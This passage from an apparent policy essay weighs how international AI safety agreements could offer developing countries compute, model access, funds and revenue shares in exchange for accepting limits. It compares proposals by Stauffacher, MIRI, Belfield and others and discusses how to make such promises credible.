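Reserved compute could be a share of existing cloud capacity or a new cluster, like the regional processor pools that participants proposed in Bridgetown. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the chips for five regional pools of 2,000 each would cost about $310 million. Buildings, networking, electricity and staff might double that. Governments could instead ask cloud companies to set capacity aside. American companies could probably spare the most, since the United States had about 75 per cent of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

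A cloud company can cancel a reservation in minutes, whereas a donor that has shipped chips to Nairobi can only stop sending spare parts and software updates. The UN (2025) recommends that countries at the earliest stages, which lack the electricity and engineers for a large cluster, combine a small local capacity with cloud services.

Cheap access to models would help such countries sooner. Dennis and colleagues calculated that sending a million tokens to one of Anthropic's models and getting a million back cost about $18 in early 2025, or 17 per cent of Ethiopia's monthly output per person. Giving 100,000 teachers and nurses that allowance every month would cost a government $21.6 million a year at list price. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast, so the same work should cost less today.

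Donors could pay this bill, or companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does. OpenAI introduced a cheaper subscription in India in 2025. But a supplier can end the service at once, by choice or on its government's orders, and war can interrupt it. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) reports that strikes on Gulf data centres in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

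Adapting an open-weight model takes little hardware. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000, could do 10²² FLOP of training in about 18 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 billion tokens of new text. Collecting that much good text in a language like Hausa would be harder than buying the chips. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models as public infrastructure, and points to Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers published its weights, data and training method. After releasing a model's weights, a supplier could restrict access only by withholding new versions.

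Guterres's proposed $3 billion capacity fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Split equally among the members of the Group of 77, it would give each about $23 million, roughly the cost of one year of the teachers' and nurses' allowance. If donors reserved it for the 40 or so least developed countries, each would get about $75 million.

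A UN fund for AI capacity building might be enough to make a start. The UN report sorts countries into five levels of AI capacity. At the lowest, most governments have no AI strategy and little expertise, and electricity and internet connections are unreliable. At the next, universities or government institutions have basic computing power and there is a small pool of professionals. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* gives the fund's initial target as $1 billion to $3 billion, which could move a set of countries from the lowest level to the next in two to four years. Contributions would be voluntary, so donors could stop giving.

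Training people to test models is cheaper. If 100 countries each employed 20 evaluators at $40,000 a year, the salaries would total $80 million. Some would emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022. Giving states a vote on the regime's thresholds would cost almost nothing, and the other members could take it away only by changing the treaty.

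The best-known plan for sharing revenue is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019. AI companies would promise, before they became enormously profitable, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues expect shareholders to resist. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Governments could instead tax the companies. According to the UN, Guterres said that the fund's $3 billion target was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. A 1 per cent levy on the revenue of a company that size would therefore fill the fund in a year.

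The table estimates what each offer would be worth to the three invented states described earlier.

| Offer | AI user | Data-centre host | Developer | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved compute | Some, if it has power and engineers | Little, since it has chips nearby | Some, if it may train on it | Cloud company cancels; donated chips age |
| Cheap use of models | High | Little | Little, since it undercuts local companies | Supplier or its government cuts access |
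| Help adapting open models | High | Some | Some, as a starting point | New releases stop |
| Capacity fund | High | Little | Little | Donors stop paying |
| Evaluation training and votes | Some | High, since inspectors would visit | High, if votes affect the cap | Trainees leave; members amend the treaty |
| Share of revenue | High but late | Some | Potentially the highest | Profits stay below the threshold, or the law changes |

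Revenue shares could matter most to the developer because they grow as AI becomes more profitable, while the other offers stay about the same size. A country that accepts a training cap gives up the most if AI becomes hugely profitable, which is also when a revenue share would pay the most.

### Is access a condition of agreement?

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing AI's benefits: development, technological independence and the interests of the leading states. Those interests include persuading other countries to accept safety rules by making benefits conditional on joining a regime. But the paper recommends starting with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and specialised tools for health or farming. That is sensible development policy, but it gives countries no reason to join a regime if they all get the help anyway.

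*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) linked access to safety more directly, combining redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) turned some of these ideas into requests for the New Delhi summit. It suggested that India use its public supercomputers to provide compute credits to partner countries, and that the summit's declaration commit signatories to open-weight models. It also recommended patent pools and tiered licences like those that widened access to medicines. The governments in New Delhi chose voluntary schemes.

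Stauffacher makes the strongest claim, in a paper published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. He argues that no binding agreement of the kind he proposes will win broad support unless the same bargain includes access, which must be "real, funded, and early". His agreement would cover only loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to models trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones.

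Stauffacher's main precedent, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, does not support so strong a claim. He notes that many developing countries think the promise of peaceful technology was poorly kept, yet nearly every country joined. His threshold is also so high that most governments would give up almost nothing by accepting it. If they refused, it would probably be because the bargain looked unfair, which is the reason he emphasises.

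The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes excluding non-members instead. Its staff wrote the agreement by Scher and colleagues discussed earlier, and an earlier version appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two of the institute's leaders. That version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would let only members own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. The treaty's agency would normally approve sales of AI chips to members and refuse sales to outsiders. Outsiders would also need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, the kind found in phones and many cars.

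The penalty for staying out would be very large. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities in a country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. The rewards for joining would be much smaller. Members would share the costs on a scale based on UN dues, while capacity-building would depend on voluntary contributions. Each member would have one vote in a general conference, and members elected by region would hold 10 of the 15 seats on the executive council.

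The later version, whose council would start with two members, gives other countries even less say. It still allows narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, according to MIRI's *Summary*, but does not guarantee anyone a model or a grant. A country that hosts data centres would have to join to keep buying chips. Barbados, which buys few advanced chips directly, might join mainly to avoid trouble with its trading partners.

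*Chips for Peace*, another proposal by O'Keefe, falls between these positions. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a coalition probably led by the United States would adopt safety regulation, limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, and share benefits to compensate members for the burden of regulation. Belfield adds a selfish reason for rich countries to include the rest. Biosafety failures in poor countries threaten rich ones, and Belfield thinks misuse of AI could too.

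### Using, holding and training

Some of these offers would spread the capabilities that the regime is meant to limit. The risk depends on whether a country gets to use a model, hold its weights or train its own.

When a country uses a model over the internet, the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, and the user cannot copy the model or remove its safeguards. Cheap access of this kind is therefore the guarantee that conflicts least with a safety regime, although a clever user may still get around the safeguards.

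A user who has a model's weights can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards. This is acceptable for a model well below the danger level, but it would defeat the purpose of the regime for a frontier model that could significantly help someone make a pathogen.

Training a model takes chips, data and skilled people, and a donor can't be sure how the recipient will use them. A regional pool of 2,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which MIRI would ban training, in about two weeks. It would take four years to reach Stauffacher's threshold of 10²⁶. The donated cluster would therefore be a serious proliferation risk under MIRI's ban and need constant inspection, but it would be harmless for years under Stauffacher's threshold. Better training methods would gradually shorten that time.

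The donors could provide compute for running models but not for training large ones. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to detect high-risk training, and MIRI's draft would let inspectors limit the connections between chips, because large training runs need fast connections. Such limits would matter little to a country that only uses AI models, but India would lose most of what it wants from the chips.

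Belfield describes a way to share a frontier model without giving up control of it. The developer would transfer the model to a licensed operator in a participating country, and the operator would serve local users. Inspectors would check that the operator did not copy the model or retrain it in dangerous ways, much as nuclear inspectors check that plants do not divert fuel. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could host such an operator and earn money from it. A foreign government would find local operation harder to interrupt than remote access, but each extra site would be another place from which the model could be stolen.

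*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* likewise calls for "controlled" flows of compute and algorithms across borders. This control makes access safe for the regime but risky for the recipient, because a supplier that can stop misuse can usually stop ordinary use too. Help with adapting older open models largely avoids this problem. Even under MIRI's limits, recipients could keep adapting models without supervision on the $500,000 cluster described above, and no supplier could take the models away, though they would be weaker than the best available.

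Access can also affect competition between states. Dennis and colleagues discuss models of AI races in which sharing technology narrows the gap and tempts a lagging country to compete when it otherwise would not. Sharing money is less likely to do this, although a government could spend the money on chips.

### Making a promise believable

A government weighs an offer by q, its estimate of the chance that the other side will keep its promise. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026), a paper written for the G7, describes current access to AI as "fragile and reversible" because a few providers can withdraw it. The paper calls for enforceable guarantees, shared infrastructure and continuity clauses. A continuity clause might require a supplier to give a year's notice and keep the old model running while a government moved its services elsewhere.

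Negotiators could require companies to sign supply contracts before the treaty takes effect. For example, the treaty might enter into force only after three named developers have each promised a stated amount of access at a fixed price. Governments would then know what they were getting before they accepted any limits. But a reluctant company could hold up the whole regime, so negotiators would probably need more candidate companies than required signatures.

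A duty can also start automatically when a set event occurs, as the Pandemic Agreement's 20 per cent production target would in a pandemic emergency. An AI treaty could require a developer that released a model scoring above a set level on a hacking test to give security teams in every member state access within 30 days. Officials would not have to negotiate during a crisis, but whoever ran the test would effectively control who got the benefit. Promises are also easy to make when the trigger is distant. A company that reached the Windfall Clause's threshold would have more money at stake than ever, and so more reason to fight the clause in court.

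Deposits do more than promises to reassure a sceptical government. Donors could pay several years of contributions into a development bank in advance, or place processors on the recipient's territory. A developer could leave a model's weights with a neutral custodian, who would pass them to a licensed operator if the developer stopped the service. This last arrangement would suit a model below the danger level better than one at the frontier.

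A deposit could change the invented AI user's decision. It needed access worth more than 35, so it turned down a promise of 100 with a 30 per cent chance of delivery, which was worth only 30. If donors deposited 20 of the 100 and the chance of receiving the other 80 stayed at 30 per cent, the offer would be worth 20 + 24 = 44, and the state would join. Donors would spend no more than they had promised, but would pay a fifth of it early.

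The last protection is a right to stop complying if the benefits stop, which the ozone treaty included in a limited form. This right puts pressure on donors only when they care whether the country complies. The United States would worry if the Emirates suspended inspections of a large data center campus. Barbados would put little pressure on the United States by suspending a ban on training, because nobody there could do that training.

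Leaving could also be dangerous for a state under a halt. MIRI's later draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members can make sure the departing state does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. A country that left because donors had cheated it could lose its chips as well as its benefits. A clause that let it suspend specific duties, such as paying dues or restricting small training runs, would penalize the donors without releasing anyone to build a dangerous model.

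### Objections

The most basic objection to access guarantees is that governments cannot promise what companies own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, answer it on moral grounds, arguing that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies as transformative as advanced AI may become. They contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than a century, with Volvo, which let any manufacturer use its 1959 seat belt without paying royalties. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it weakens once people's basic needs are met and that it is unclear whether the duty falls on companies or states.

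Governments can buy access, tax profits or make supply a condition of a licence, whereas a moral claim does not oblige a company to deliver anything. According to allAfrica, Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. The EU or India could also make supply a condition of market access, but a small country could not.

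Another objection is that conditional access is coercion. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a leading state that restricts a technology trade would otherwise have spread, then offers to lift the restriction in return for a signature. A useful test is whether the country would end up better off than it was before the regime existed. A new grant passes this test. Permission to buy chips that were freely on sale the year before does not, which is a problem for both Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and MIRI's draft. MIRI could answer that large clusters are themselves dangerous, so denying them would make sense as a safety measure even if it persuaded no country to join. That argument is much stronger for a 10,000-chip cluster than for the ordinary chips in a car.

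A generous offer can also become coercive once the recipient depends on it, as the case of reactor fuel suggests. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that schemes under American or Chinese control leave recipients exposed, and favour arrangements with more centres of power. Contracts with two suppliers from rival countries would help, though each supplier might demand that the buyer drop the other.

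Critics also expect donors to default. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Dennis and colleagues note that a broken promise can leave a country that planned around the help worse off than no promise would. This is a reason to prefer small deposits to large pledges, and to spend early money on things a country can keep, such as trained people, local data and models.

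Finally, the market may spread AI without any guarantee. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open models and that prices keep falling. As with the free Chinese models, this is a strong objection to guarantees if the regime only requires testing, but a much weaker one if it restricts open models or chip sales. Members of such a regime would be cutting off the supply that made a guarantee unnecessary, and countries that had relied on it could reasonably ask for a replacement.
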